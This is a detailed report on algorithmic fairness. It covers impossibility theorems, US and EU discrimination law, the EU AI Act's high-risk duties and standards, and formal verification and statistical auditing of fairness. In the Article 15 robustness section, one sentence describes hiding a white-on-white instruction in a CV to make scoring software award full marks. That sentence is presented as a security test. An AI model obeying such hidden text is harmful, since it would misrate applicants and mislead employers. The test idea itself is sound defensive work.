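Chouldechova showed that Northpointe and ProPublica were asking for things that conflict. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. With PPV for the positive predictive value and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and suppose that both have a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35:

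| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated higher risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone rated higher risk (previous row divided by 0.6) | 542 | 433 |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A group's base rate, predictive value and false negative rate together determine its false positive rate, so the groups' false positive rates can differ even if nobody intended to treat them differently.

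A court could instead require equal error rates, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. If both error rates were 35 percent in each group, 65 percent of the people rated higher risk in one group would reoffend, but only 55 percent in the other. A judge who knew this would have reason to give the same rating less weight for people in the second group, which would bring race back into the decision.

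Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They require calibration within each group. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Call these averages $y$ and $x$. Calibration makes a whole group's average score equal to its base rate, so

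$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(1-y) = (1-p)\,x$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same across groups but the base rate $p$ is not, this can hold for both groups only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come very close to meeting all these conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to human judges, so a court would face the same conflict without the software.

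### Error rates in United States law

No federal discrimination statute expressly requires equal error rates. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that they deserve attention. In her view, equally reliable scores bear on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness mainly concerns how the judge treats people. Any threshold trades the harm of detaining harmless people against the harm of releasing dangerous ones, so Hellman compares the number of false positives with the number of false negatives. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. This might mean that the courts were more willing to risk detaining harmless people if they were Black.

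Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. She argues that discrimination law gives developers more freedom than they assume to use race to make a model more accurate, which would reduce the problem. Her measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, can differ between groups even when their error rates are equal. In the example where all the error rates are 35 percent, the group with the higher base rate has one false positive for each false negative, and the other group has 1.5.

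Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji are more sceptical of such measures. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), they argue that computer scientists have borrowed legal terms but misunderstood the law behind them. Chien and colleagues cite several scholars with similar concerns and add that fairness metrics deal poorly with causes. This matters in a disparate impact case because a gap in false positive rates does not identify the practice that caused a disparity or rule out a good justification for it.

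A group's error rate can also change without any change in how the model rates its existing members. In the example above, the group with a base rate of 50 percent has a false positive rate of 43 percent. If the police start arresting 500 more members of that group for trivial offences, and the model correctly rates them all as low risk, the false positive rate falls to 22 percent, even though the same 217 people are still wrongly rated higher risk.

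Making scores equally reliable also creates legal difficulties. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 48 percent of women, so the label meant different things for men and women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because doing so made the scores more accurate. An employer that adjusted test scores by sex for the same reason would break the 1991 ban.

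Regulators have used unequal error rates as evidence in at least one case. Chien and colleagues describe the Federal Trade Commission's action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition meant to spot known shoplifters. The commission alleged that false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers, and Rite Aid settled. Error rates suit this case better than they suit COMPAS, because an investigator can check whether a customer is the person in the photograph, and every false match puts an innocent customer under suspicion. The commission relied on its power over unfair business practices, so the case does not show that discrimination law requires equal error rates.

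### Error rates in EU equality law

The EU equality directives don't mention error rates either. Meding warns that because some fairness metrics are incompatible, a company can pick whichever one makes its model look fair, which he calls "fairness hacking". He also cites Philipp Hacker's distinction between biased training data and real differences between groups. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A model whose error rates are equal when measured against arrests could then have unequal error rates when measured against crimes.

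Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed conditional demographic disparity, develop this concern in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They ask whether a model that perfectly reproduced the outcomes in its data would pass each test. Such a model makes no errors, so it has equal error rates and is calibrated, even if the outcomes reflect past discrimination. They call the metrics that this model always satisfies "bias preserving". Comparing its approval rates across groups can still reveal a disparity. They argue that EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as stop new discrimination, so a company that relies on a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the disparity that remains.

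This reading explains why indirect discrimination cases usually start with who was disadvantaged rather than who was misjudged. Accuracy still matters when a company has to justify the disadvantage. A lender could not easily fix unequal error rates by giving women and men different thresholds, because that would normally be direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented.

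### What the theorem proves about legal duties

A law that required both equal error rates and equally reliable scores would be impossible to obey in most real cases. No discrimination law in the United States or the EU requires both, so the theorem does not show that existing law is contradictory. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one property over the other. A court might reasonably care more about error rates when deciding whom to detain, and more about reliability when deciding who needs extra support.

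A company could cite the theorem to defend only part of a gap in error rates, and that part shrinks as the model improves. With base rates of 50 and 40 percent, a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates are 10 and about 7 percent, instead of 43 and 29. If COMPAS had matched its overall predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for both races, ProPublica's base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points, and the false negative rates also differed by 20 points. Northpointe would therefore still have to explain why its errors were more unequal than the base rates required.

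## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires companies to check a high-risk system before they sell it, whereas people usually turn to EU equality law after a model has disadvantaged them. Articles 9 to 15 set out what companies have to check but rarely specify what result is good enough. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer.

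The requirements for recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

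### Sorting the duties

Suppose a provider sells software that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and employers interview everyone who scores 70 or more. The table sorts the provider's duties by what a tester would have to examine. The quotations come from the amended text of the Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Article | Requirement | What a tester would examine | Words that leave the pass mark open |
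|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The organisation, with some tests of the system | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Suitable data | The data | "sufficiently representative"; free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The organisation | "clear and comprehensive" |
| 12 | Automatic logs | The software around the model | "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
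| 13 | Transparency for deployers | The software and its instructions | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Human oversight | The software and the people using it | "commensurate with the risks" |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The model, and for security the software around it | "appropriate level"; "as resilient as possible" |

Only Article 15 is mainly about the model.

### Accuracy and robustness

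Article 15 requires the provider to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric was used to measure this. The provider chooses the metric. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks, which may eventually narrow the choice.

The CV company could keep 2,000 past applications out of training, ask experienced recruiters to mark each one as suitable or unsuitable, and declare that the model agrees with them at least 85 percent of the time. If it agrees on 1,720 applications (86 percent), the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could still be slightly below 85 percent.

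Even a reliable accuracy figure of 85 percent might be worthless. If only one applicant in ten is suitable, a program that rejects everyone is right 90 percent of the time. The provider would do better to report the share of suitable applicants the model selects and the share of selected applicants who are suitable. None of these figures shows whether the recruiters were good judges of who would do well in the job.

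To test robustness, the provider could make harmless changes to 500 CVs, such as a different date format or a few spelling mistakes, and require that no more than 2 percent of them cross the 70-point threshold as a result. To test security, it could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction to award full marks. These tests cover only the changes and tricks that somebody thought of. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, so the provider would have to repeat the tests.

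### Representative data

To test compliance with Article 10, the provider could compare its training data with the people who apply for the relevant jobs. If women send in 40 percent of applications but only 22 percent of the training CVs came from women, the data would fail a test that allows a five-point difference. The tester chooses the five-point limit, since the Act only requires the data to be "sufficiently representative".

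Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. If a model was trained on past hiring decisions, the provider is assuming that employers hired the suitable people. The provider could test this assumption by having recruiters rate 400 old CVs with the names removed, then comparing how often men and women with the same rating were hired. If 60 percent of the men were hired but only 45 percent of the women, the model was probably trained on biased examples.

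Representative data can still produce a model that works badly for a minority. Suppose women submit 10 percent of applications for engineering jobs, and the training data match this exactly, with 9,000 CVs from men and 1,000 from women. One possible model is wrong about 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, which makes 1,200 mistakes. Another is wrong about 13 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, which makes 1,270. A training method that minimises total mistakes will select the first model, and a test of the data alone would not reveal its higher error rate for women.

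### Risk management, records and oversight

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a testable property. Providers must test a system before they sell it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "prior" stops a provider from running ten tests and reporting only the one it passed. The CV company could commit in January to finding at least 80 percent of suitable applicants, with 95 percent confidence, and run the test in March. But the company sets the threshold itself and judges whether the remaining risk of rejecting good applicants is acceptable, so it could follow the procedure carefully and still use a threshold that is far too low.

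The documentation under Article 11 has to demonstrate that the system complies. Checking that every required heading is there proves very little. A better test is to hand the documents to an engineer who did not work on the system and see whether they can reproduce the declared accuracy. That still wouldn't expose a bad result that the provider left out. (Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which could make this test harder to pass. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms, which EU law calls small mid-cap enterprises.)

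To test the logs that Article 12 requires, the provider could pick 100 old scores and check whether the logs show when the system produced each one and which model version it used. This test would not show whether anyone reads the logs.

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. To test this, the provider could give the instructions to 30 recruiters and ask them what a score of 72 means. If ten of them wrongly think it means a 72 percent chance of doing the job well, the instructions need rewriting. This test does not check whether rejected applicants understand the score. Their right to an explanation comes from Article 86.

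Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A stop button is easy to test. To test whether human oversight catches errors in hiring software, the provider could give wrong scores to 50 of 500 applications and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct only 15, they are probably trusting the software too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". The test may overestimate how many errors recruiters catch in normal work, because they may be more careful when they know they are being tested and less careful when they have hundreds of CVs to review.

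### Whether the Act covers biased outputs

It is unclear whether the Act requires the provider in the engineering example to compare the model's mistakes for men and women. Article 10 tells providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for "possible biases". Meding argues that this covers only the data. Most fairness metrics, such as comparisons of selection rates or error rates, measure the model's outputs, so they do not apply directly. There are fewer established methods for finding bias in data, and the Act does not define "bias". Meding adds that nobody can reliably predict from a dataset how a large model will treat a particular person.

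Article 15(4) covers biased outputs only when they influence later inputs, and only in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the CV software retrains every month on the people whom employers interviewed, and employers interview the people it recommends. An early preference for men would reinforce itself, and the provider must reduce that risk "as far as possible". This duty would not apply if the provider had frozen the model before selling it, even if the model had the same preference.

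Meding reads ordinary equality law as filling the gap. A woman rejected for a job could still sue for indirect discrimination, and the employer could not defend itself just by pointing out that the provider had examined its data.

Others give the Act a wider scope. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) want assessors to check that providers apply fairness metrics across protected groups to both models and data. They base this check on an auditing manual, so it is better evidence of good practice than of what the Act requires. A draft European standard on bias also covers bias from "algorithm design choices", according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Meding doubts that standards bodies can properly go further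 than the Act, but accepts that they sometimes do.

The best argument for the wider view comes from other parts of the Act. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". An annex on documentation requires providers to list the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

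Meding seems right about Article 10, but Article 9 probably does require some check of the outputs, even if the annex only makes providers describe whatever metrics they used. Meding accepts that Article 9 indirectly requires providers to identify and analyse discrimination, and it is hard to see how a provider could do that without ever comparing results for men and women. Article 9 does not specify which metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

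### Sensitive data for finding bias

A provider can't compare results across ethnic groups without knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things. (Sex and age are not on its list of special categories, so the comparison of men and women does not depend on this rule.)

The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now rely on the exception to check how the CV software treats its own applicants. Article 4a allows the newly covered groups to use the exception but doesn't require them to look for bias.

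A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit who can see the sensitive data, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why it needed the data. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such use remain "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reported, and the final text kept those words.

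Another condition forbids the company to pass the data to anyone else or give them access. This could make recruitment software awkward to test, because the employer may know applicants' ethnicity while the provider has the model and the expertise. Under this exception, the employer apparently couldn't send the records to the provider, so it would have to run the tests itself and report only the overall results.

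### Attempts to translate the whole Act

Buscemi and colleagues' framework, revised in April 2026, divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 smaller ones, with 66 checks in all. They class only 13 of the checks as tests, which examine how a system behaves. The other 53 are controls, which examine procedures and documents.

Some of those tests measure the model's behaviour less directly than the label suggests. The fairness test requires the assessor to verify that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups. The CV company would pass by calculating the selection rate for each group, however unequal the rates were. Another test requires a model's confidence scores to be "appropriately aligned" with its performance, which repeats the Act's vague word.

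The researchers tried the framework on software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. Under fairness in data, they recorded that they had balanced the types of attack in the dataset. That is sensible for software that doesn't make decisions about people, but it leaves the fairness checks untested on systems that do, where they matter most. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as complete or binding. It seems most useful for checking that an assessor hasn't forgotten a whole category of evidence.

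*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), by Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, extends the quality models that software engineers use, which are lists of attributes such as reliability and security. It adds attributes that the Act needs and existing lists lack, then links each legal requirement to attributes that engineers could make measurable. It also uses "contracts" between the companies in a supply chain, in which each company guarantees something on stated conditions. For the CV software, one company might guarantee that it reads employment dates correctly from 99 percent of CVs, and the provider might guarantee the model's accuracy only if that is true. These contracts make it clearer who is responsible for a failure, but someone still has to choose thresholds such as the 99 percent.

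In October 2024, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues published COMPL-AI, an early attempt to turn the Act's requirements into tests for language models. They linked principles in the Act to existing benchmarks, ran these on 12 models, and found weaknesses in both the models and the benchmarks, in areas including robustness and fairness. Those models are now old. A more lasting problem is that a provider can build many different products on one language model, so the model's benchmark results are weak evidence of how the CV software treats applicants. That treatment also depends on the provider's instructions to the model and on the employer's threshold.

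### Testing a compliance score

The most precise of these translations is a formula. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate ten methods of explaining a model by how well they suit the Act's various duties. They consider three categories of property. One is faithfulness to the model. Another is robustness, which means that similar cases get similar explanations and that the explanations are hard to manipulate. The last is complexity, which can mean brevity or detail depending on the provision. For each method, they calculate

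$$w_p = \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s \, q_s}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} w_p$$

Here $q_s$ is the method's mark out of five for property $s$, divided by five. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 if the law makes the property mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the law requires it only partly. The weighted average for category $p$ is $w_p$, and the final score $S$ is the unweighted average of $w_p$ over the $n$ categories that the provision requires. A method scores zero if it does not perform the required task, for example if it explains single decisions when the law requires a description of the whole model.

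The research team chose these weights, which are not in the Act. A legal expert on the team read the provisions and decided which properties were mandatory. ChatGPT generated first estimates for the marks out of five, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

For technical documentation under Article 11, the winner was SHAP, the tool based on Shapley values. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to help extract if-then rules, came next. Partial dependence plots, which are curves of how the average prediction changes with one feature, were third. The last column shows what happens if the level of detail counts for half the score instead of a third:

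| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Detail | Score with equal categories | Score if detail counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Partial dependence plots | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

When the weight on detail rises from a third to a half, SHAP falls from first to third among these methods. RuleSHAP overtakes it once that weight exceeds 40 percent. Article 11 does not specify either weight, and detail surely matters in documentation.

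The result also depends on the marks each method receives. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness are based on exact calculations, but Sovrano and colleagues note that faster approximate versions can be less faithful. If an approximate version of SHAP lost one point for naming irrelevant factors and another for missing relevant ones, RuleSHAP would outscore it by 0.73 to 0.71.

Sovrano and colleagues raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings stayed the same. But every property they require for Article 11 is mandatory, so equal changes to the weights cancel out in the formula and could not have changed the Article 11 ranking. They did not report varying the balance between categories, although they mention that others could. SHAP's lead is more robust for explanations to individuals under Article 86, where it stays ahead until brevity counts for almost half the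 score.

The researchers say their scores do not prove compliance, but the scheme is still a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. They published every mark and weight, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result.

### Harmonised standards

Companies are waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical documents that set out how to meet the Act's requirements. A recognised European standards body writes them at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission calls this "presumption of conformity".

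CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, are responsible for developing standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked for standards on subjects including risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

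The draft European standards (marked "prEN") most relevant to bias are prEN 18283, on managing bias, and prEN 18284, on dataset quality. ETUC describes prEN 18284 as defining metrics for representativeness, completeness and correctness, which would give everyone the same way to measure the CV company's training data. The descriptions do not mention thresholds for passing.

The committee planned to send both drafts to the Commission by mid-June 2026, ahead of public consultation. They were still drafts in July, as was the standard on risk management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The work on accuracy and robustness is harder to follow. In February it was the second part of a draft called prEN 18229. By July that draft had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the data sheet listed no general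 standard for accuracy or robustness among the major projects.

By then the committee had finished EN 18286, on quality management. The draft had failed its first vote in January, after drawing 1,288 comments. EN 18286 is the first of the main standards to appear, but it covers how companies should organise their work and is among the least directly concerned with the properties of models. Following it creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it.

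CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the consultation on it goes well. They will deal with any comments in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. A sound criticism of the bias standard could therefore go unanswered while companies are already relying on it.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

Standards bodies have long settled questions such as how strong a lift cable must be, and they are now handling questions about rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, objects to how they are doing this. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that large technology companies dominated the standards committee and that the committee's minutes and members' names were not public.

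The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. In her September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also pointed out that the Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law. This makes secrecy about who drafts the standards harder to defend, since people can normally find out who drafted a law.

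The Commission replied in February 2026 that European product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the technical details. Seven of its officials observe the committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited. It had also told the complainant that an exceptionally high number of the experts came from civil society. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026).

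That outcome concerns the Commission's conduct, and the complaint about who makes the choices is still serious. The Commission's review works well when the Act is specific. If a standard on logging left out something that Article 12 requires, an official could compare the two texts and reject the standard. But if the bias standard let the CV software select women at 80 percent of the rate for men, the official could compare that number only with words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies with the law.

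It would be better for the experts to define how to measure a gap and for legislators to decide how large it may be. The Act also allows the Commission to issue its own "common specifications" instead, and the Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would use them to replace a deficient standard.

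## What proofs, samples and outside audits can establish

Once someone has decided how to measure a gap and how large a gap is allowed, a tester must still check whether a particular model stays within the limit. A mathematical proof can cover every possible applicant, but only for some properties and fairly small models. Most audits rely on samples instead, and outside auditors often see only what the company shows them.

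### Searching for an unfair pair

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) explains the search with a small neural network for hiring. The network's inputs are an applicant's interview score (1 to 5), years of experience (0 to 5) and sex, so there are 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. A computer can try them all, and will find that the network accepts a woman who scored 1 and has three years of experience but rejects a man with the same record.

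Larger models have too many pairs to try. One credit-risk network that Kim and colleagues tested has over 435 trillion possible inputs. Researchers therefore translate the model into equations and make two copies. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a tool that joins the two copies into one network. The researchers then use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Here the conditions are that both copies receive the same interview score and experience but a different sex, and that their decisions differ. The solver finds a pair of applicants who meet these conditions, proves that none exists or runs out of time. Anyone can confirm a pair by running the model on both applicants.

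FairQuant saves time by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. Among applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5, the hiring network's output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. The network accepts anyone whose output is above zero, so it accepts both the woman and the man in all 12 of these pairs. That settles 40 percent of all pairs at once, and FairQuant then splits the remaining range and repeats the calculation.

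A result of "no such pair" is a strong guarantee because it covers applicants nobody has seen yet. It holds only for the ranges the tester entered, so it would not cover someone with 20 years of experience, and only if the equations match the software the company runs. Like deleting sex from the inputs, passing this test does not stop the model from using proxies for sex.

If changing only an applicant's protected characteristic never changes a model's decision, then a model that never receives the characteristic could make all the same decisions. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a network that a solver has proved fair in this sense, then train it only in ways that preserve that fairness. A company could get the same guarantee with less work by removing the characteristic from the model's inputs.

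A solver is more useful when the law allows a characteristic but restricts how a model may use it. Under Regulation B, a lender could use a solver to search for an applicant aged 62 or over who would score higher if they were younger. Nobody could check this by reading a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. If the solver proved that no such applicant exists, the lender would have met the part of the age rule that compares older applicants with younger ones.

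### How large a model can be

Zhang and Sun describe an earlier study of 25 neural networks in which a solver found unfair pairs in 19, could not decide about six and proved none fair. A single unfair pair among trillions is enough to fail a network, so researchers have started to measure how many possible inputs are affected.

Kim and colleagues found at least one unfair pair in each of 32 networks. Their method took 101 seconds to prove that a network with 10,000 neurons, which predicted reoffending from COMPAS data, was fair for 97.6 percent of possible inputs and unfair for the rest. For a network with only 128 neurons, which predicted income, the method left 81 percent of possible inputs undecided. The first network had six input variables and the second had 13, which probably mattered more than the number of neurons.

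Many lenders use models that add up the results of many decision trees. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) calculated the exact share of unfair inputs for models with 50 small trees, in 131 seconds on average. In one model, trained on data about law students, about 0.09 percent of possible inputs belonged to an unfair pair. Two of the four testing tools they tried found no such pair in an hour, so a test that finds no problem can be weak evidence that none exists.

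Larger models are still difficult. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the number of unfair regions in models with 10 to 100 trees. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, they solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and fewer than half of those with more than 400 split conditions, such as "income below $40,000".

*NNV3* (2026) describes software that certifies the decision for one person at a time. With networks of 24 and 50 neurons, it did so for 87 to 89 percent of people, in under a second each. When the test also let the other facts about a person vary, the share fell to about a quarter at the widest range. The software does not yet handle attention, a component of modern language models, so it cannot check a language model that reads CVs.

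The percentages for whole models are easy to misread because they weight every possible input equally. If one of the 30 pairs in the hiring example is unfair, it counts as about 3 percent, even if a fifth of real applicants have that interview score and experience. Kim and colleagues note that their method can also work with a more realistic distribution.

### Proofs about groups

Selection rates depend on who applies, so a proof about them has to assume a population of applicants. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, an early tool for such proofs. The user supplies the decision model and a second program that generates applicants with stated probabilities. FairSquare then tightens the upper and lower bounds on the ratio of two groups' selection rates until both bounds are on the same side of the pass mark.

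In one example, a hiring rule considers experience and college rank but not ethnicity, and minority applicants tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that the rule selected minority applicants at less than 90 percent of the rate for everyone else. When the researchers made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 90 percent.

FairSquare was also tested on 39 problems that compared women with men, with a pass mark of 85 percent. It solved 32, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The models were tiny, and it failed on all three problems involving a neural network with three inputs and two hidden neurons. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method that calculates similar bounds for neural networks by repeatedly splitting the range of inputs.

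One small decision tree that did not use sex as an input passed when the researchers assumed that applicants' characteristics were unrelated to each other, but failed when they used a population with realistic correlations. A lender that can choose the population can therefore influence the result without changing its model.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish an official population model, based for example on census data, which would prevent companies from picking a convenient one. But a lender's applicants may differ a lot from the general public. Courts face the same problem when claimants rely on national statistics.

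### How many people a sample needs

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) replaces FairSquare's exact calculation with an estimate based on random applicants drawn from the population model, which has a small risk of error. An auditor with records of real decisions can sample those instead of using a population model, but the records must cover enough people for a reliable estimate.

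Suppose a model selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With only 100 people in each group, the auditor would miss this ten-point gap about 70 percent of the time.

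| What the auditor compares | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 percent and 40 percent | 385 |
| The same rates, as one of ten comparisons | About 650 |
| The same rates, with group membership guessed correctly 80 percent of the time | About 1,075 |
| 50 percent and 45 percent | About 1,560 |

The second row uses a stricter test because an auditor who makes ten separate comparisons at the 5 percent level has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

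Auditing a small subgroup requires many more applications. Suppose white men make up half of the applicants and Black women 5 percent, with selection rates of 50 and 40 percent. Because the comparison group is large, the auditor needs only about 208 Black women to detect the difference. But finding that many would take about 4,160 applications, compared with 770 when men and women apply in equal numbers.

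### When race has to be guessed

Many companies don't record applicants' race. Chien and colleagues describe a common substitute, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from surnames, addresses and census data. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements provided for a version of this method.

The method starts with a surname. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans but only 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black rises to

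$$\frac{0.4 \times 2}{0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 73\%$$

Wrong guesses about race usually make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose half of the applicants are Black and half are white, the lender approves 40 percent of the Black applicants and 50 percent of the white applicants, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80 percent of each group. Each labelled group then includes some people from the other, so the approval rate is 42 percent for those labelled Black and 48 percent for those labelled white. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, which is why the test in the third row of the table requires so many people.

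But this assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods are more likely to be labelled white, and they may also have higher incomes. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of the Black applicants whom the auditor mislabels and 35 percent of the other Black applicants, so that the overall rate for Black applicants is still 40 percent. Suppose it also approves 40 percent of the mislabelled white applicants and 52.5 percent of the other white applicants, so that the overall rate for white applicants is still 50 percent. The auditor would then measure a gap of 18 points, almost twice the real one. A larger sample would not fix this. To check how the mistakes relate to the decisions, the auditor would need some applicants to state their own race.

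### What an outsider can learn

A refused applicant can check whether the lender used the right data and whether its letter makes sense, but usually can't check whether the stated reason is the real one. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare this to being turned away by a nightclub bouncer, who can hide a discriminatory reason behind an acceptable one. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one district and tells an applicant who earns $45,000 that their income is too low. A lender with a minimum income of $50,000 would have sent the same letter. The applicant could expose the lie by finding someone from another district who earned less, had otherwise identical data and was approved, but few applicants could do that.

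An auditor with unlimited queries can invent pairs of applicants who should be treated alike and check whether the model treats them differently. One difference proves that an unfair pair exists, but for a complicated model, queries can't prove that there are none. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs reveal no difference, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that differences occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs chosen this way. Queries won't reveal who actually applied, how often staff overruled the model or which alternatives the company rejected.

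Investigators with full access to the model, the records and the staff can answer those questions. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, the bank could identify the factors behind each complainant's result. Chien and colleagues report that the regulator analysed the lending data and found no unlawful discrimination. The complainants could not have established this themselves.

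Even agencies that can demand documents often receive incomplete or inconsistent ones, either because the company kept poor records or because it is withholding information. Public data can help. US mortgage lenders must report data on their lending, and borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited research based on that data.

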